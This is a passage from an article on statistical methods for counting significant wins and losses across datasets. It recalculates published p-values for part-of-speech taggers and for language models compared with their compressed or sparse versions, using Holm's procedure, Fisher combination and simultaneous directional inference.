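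The accuracies in the same paper contradict this. Char→Tag is more accurate than MIMICK in 7 of the 11 languages with significant results, and in 3 of the 6 identified by Holm's procedure. In Tamil it leads by 3.4 percentage points. The procedures worked correctly, but the p-values didn't come from a test of whether MIMICK was better.

The paper doesn't say whether these p-values are one-sided or two-sided. It describes the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis as a difference symmetric around zero, which suggests a two-sided test. But all 23 p-values are below 0.5, which suggests one-sided tests in favour of whichever tagger was ahead. If the taggers were equally good in the 12 languages without a significant result, two-sided p-values for those languages would all fall below 0.5 only about one time in 8,000.

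A recount in MIMICK's favour therefore has to allow for the published p-values being either one-sided or two-sided. If a published p-value p is one-sided in favour of the leader, the p-value for MIMICK is p where MIMICK leads and 1 − p where it trails. If p is two-sided, the corresponding values are p/2 and 1 − p/2. The last two columns below and all the counts based on them are new calculations from the published figures.

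| Language | MIMICK's lead (points) | Published p-value | For MIMICK, if published value is one-sided | For MIMICK, if published value is two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +3.85 | 0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Hungarian | +3.10 | 0.00000001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Czech | +0.64 | 0.00003 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Russian | +1.07 | 0.0081 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Arabic | +0.09 | 0.0731 | 0.073 | 0.037 |
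| Swedish | +0.03 | 0.0939 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Kazakh | +0.31 | 0.0944 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Danish | +0.17 | 0.1016 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Turkish | +1.37 | 0.1461 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| Bulgarian | +0.13 | 0.1957 | 0.196 | 0.098 |
| Romanian | +0.22 | 0.2198 | 0.220 | 0.110 |
| Persian | +0.05 | 0.4450 | 0.445 | 0.223 |
| Italian | +0.05 | 0.4812 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| Spanish | −0.30 | 0.1176 | 0.882 | 0.941 |
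| Hebrew | −0.24 | 0.1025 | 0.898 | 0.949 |
| Latvian | −0.17 | 0.0623 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| Vietnamese | −0.63 | 0.0359 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Hindi | −0.15 | 0.0288 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| English | −0.44 | 0.0208 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Greek | −0.42 | 0.0104 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Indonesian | −0.47 | 0.0008 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tamil | −3.42 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Basque | −1.57 | 0.0000000004 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

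Under Holm's procedure, the difference is significant for Chinese, Hungarian and Czech in both cases. Russian is excluded because its p-value, whether 0.008 or 0.004, is above the fourth threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

For the Fisher count, we first treat the published p-values as one-sided. To test whether MIMICK is better in at least three languages, we drop the two smallest p-values and combine the other 21. The negative logarithm of their product is 31.90, which gives a combined p-value of 0.017, so the test passes. To test for at least four, we also drop the p-value for Czech. For the remaining 20, the negative logarithm is 21.45 and the combined p-value is 0.35, so the test fails and the count is 3.

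If the published p-values are two-sided, the count is 4, because the test for four languages passes narrowly, with a combined p-value of 0.045, and the test for five fails at 0.19. The published count of 16 comes from running the same procedure on the unadjusted p-values, which gives 0.046 for 16 languages and 0.077 for 17.

The same calculation in Char→Tag's favour gives almost the same results. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the published p-values are one-sided and the second if they are two-sided.

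| Count at 0.05 | Published for MIMICK | MIMICK better | Char→Tag better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11 | 4 or 7 | 7 or 8 |
| Holm | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fisher | 16 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

If the published p-values are two-sided, the count of 16 is a valid lower bound on the number of languages in which the taggers differ, whichever tagger is better. But it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that MIMICK's advantage is more widespread than the plain count suggests.

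The recount assumes that the tagger with the higher published accuracy also did better in the test. The test used the accuracy on each sentence, while the table gives accuracy over all words, so the better tagger could differ between the two where the lead is tiny, as in Swedish.

The ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, lists no correction to the article by Dror and colleagues.

### Counting wins and losses together

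Two separate one-sided analyses, one for each tagger, can each produce a false claim 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false claim can reach 10%. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) describes methods that keep this combined chance at 5%. These methods use two null hypotheses for each dataset, that A is no better than B and that B is no better than A.

The simplest of these methods applies Holm's procedure to all 2N one-sided p-values, or 46 for the taggers. The first threshold is 0.05/46, or 0.0011. The sixth-smallest p-value, for Indonesian, is at most 0.0008, which is below its threshold of 0.0012. The next, for Russian, is above its threshold. The procedure therefore identifies the same six languages as before, but now also shows which tagger is better in each. MIMICK is better in Chinese, Hungarian and Czech, and Char→Tag is better in Basque, Tamil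 and Indonesian.

A researcher who only needs to distinguish "A is better" from "A is not better" can use more lenient thresholds. Exactly one of those two statements is true for each dataset, so only N null hypotheses can be true at once, and Bonferroni's threshold is α/N instead of α/(2N).

Heller and Solari also propose a method that counts wins and losses without having to name them all:

1. For each dataset, take the one-sided p-value in favour of the algorithm that is ahead.
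2. Double it, because the data determined the direction.
3. Apply Goeman and Solari's method for subsets to the datasets where A leads, and again to those where B leads.

If the published p-values are one-sided, Fisher's combined test gives lower bounds of 3 languages where MIMICK is better and 4 where Char→Tag is better. If they are two-sided, the bounds are 6 and 7. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% probability if the languages are independent. Each lower bound also sets an upper limit for the other algorithm, because the two can't both be better in the same language. With bounds of 6 and 7, MIMICK is better in at least 6 and at most 16 of the 23 languages.

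These lower bounds can be higher than the one-sided Fisher counts of 3 or 4. The one-sided count for MIMICK includes ten p-values near 1 from the languages where it scores lower, and these weaken the evidence from the other languages. Choosing the direction first avoids this but requires doubling every p-value.

### Language models and their compressed versions

Data published by Kübler and colleagues allow a similar recount for language models. They compared several models with compressed versions of themselves on six benchmarks and reported how many questions only the original got right and how many only the compressed version did. The exact McNemar test can be calculated from these two numbers alone. Their analysis combines the benchmarks into overall tests and doesn't count wins, so the p-values and win counts below are new calculations.

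The first comparison is between Mistral Small 3.1 and a version that stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the original performs better.

| Benchmark | Only the original right | Only the compressed version right | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64 | 34 | 0.0016 | 0.0083 |
| MMLU-Pro | 490 | 418 | 0.0092 | 0.0100 |
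| MATH | 577 | 504 | 0.0143 | 0.0125 |
| GPQA | 68 | 49 | 0.048 | 0.0167 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 219 | 191 | 0.091 | 0.0250 |
| MuSR | 36 | 39 | 0.68 | 0.0500 |

The plain count of benchmarks with a significant difference is 4. Holm's procedure identifies only two of them, IFEval and MMLU-Pro. The Fisher count is 3, because the combined p-value is 0.0099 for a difference on at least three benchmarks and 0.071 for a difference on at least four.

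The p-value for GPQA is too small because many questions are counted two or three times, which has the same effect as repeated runs. The 1,192 items combine three nested versions of the benchmark, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. Without the duplicates, the win would probably not be significant and the plain count would fall to 3. The Fisher count would remain 3 even if the true p-value for GPQA were 0.3.

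The direction also matters in the second comparison. Llama 3.1 8B has a sparse version, in which two of every four weights are zero and further training makes up for some of the loss.

| Benchmark | Original's accuracy | Sparse version's accuracy | Only the original right | Only the sparse version right | One-sided p-value for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.0% | 12.7% | 632 | 316 | < 0.0001 |
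| MMLU-Pro | 32.9% | 29.4% | 1,428 | 1,006 | < 0.0001 |
| GPQA | 29.6% | 28.5% | 195 | 182 | 0.27 |
| BBH | 46.4% | 46.5% | 636 | 641 | 0.46 |
| IFEval | 8.0% | 13.3% | 27 | 56 | 0.0010 |
| MuSR | 38.5% | 46.6% | 63 | 124 | < 0.0001 |

Applying Holm's procedure to all 12 one-sided p-values gives significant differences on four of the six benchmarks. The original model is better on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and the sparse version is better on IFEval and MuSR. Someone who counted significant differences without checking their direction could report four wins for either model.

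In Kübler and colleagues' pooled test, the sparse version dropped 2.6 points overall, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. That is correct for the pool as a whole, but two thirds of the questions come from MATH and MMLU-Pro, so the sparse version's gains on the two smallest benchmarks barely affect the total.

*Performance stability despite iteration* compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with ChatGPT-5.2 on the four units of China's medical licensing examination. DeepSeek scores higher on all four, but the difference is significant on only one. The plain, Holm and Fisher counts are all 1, so correcting for multiple tests removes no claims here. The published p-values match a test that treats the models as having answered different questions. A paired test would probably have had more power.

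Other papers from 2026 vary in how much they report about which model did better. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports, for each pair of language models, the share of 18 test conditions with a significant difference after Bonferroni correction. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss 20B differed significantly in 12 of the 18, but the table doesn't show which model did better in any of them.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) reports wins and losses separately. It compares a new way of shortening prompts with the best of seven existing methods in 56 settings, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each dataset. The new method has no significant wins and nine significant losses, and the other 47 results are inconclusive. Had the paper reported only nine significant differences, readers might have assumed that some favoured the new method.

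*Prove What You Can* (2026) compares a new method for logical reasoning with six others, using five language models and two datasets. It reports that 48 of the 60 tests have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 and that 25 remain significant after Holm's procedure. The new method is ahead of one of the six, Logic-LM, in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but only one of those leads is significant after the correction.
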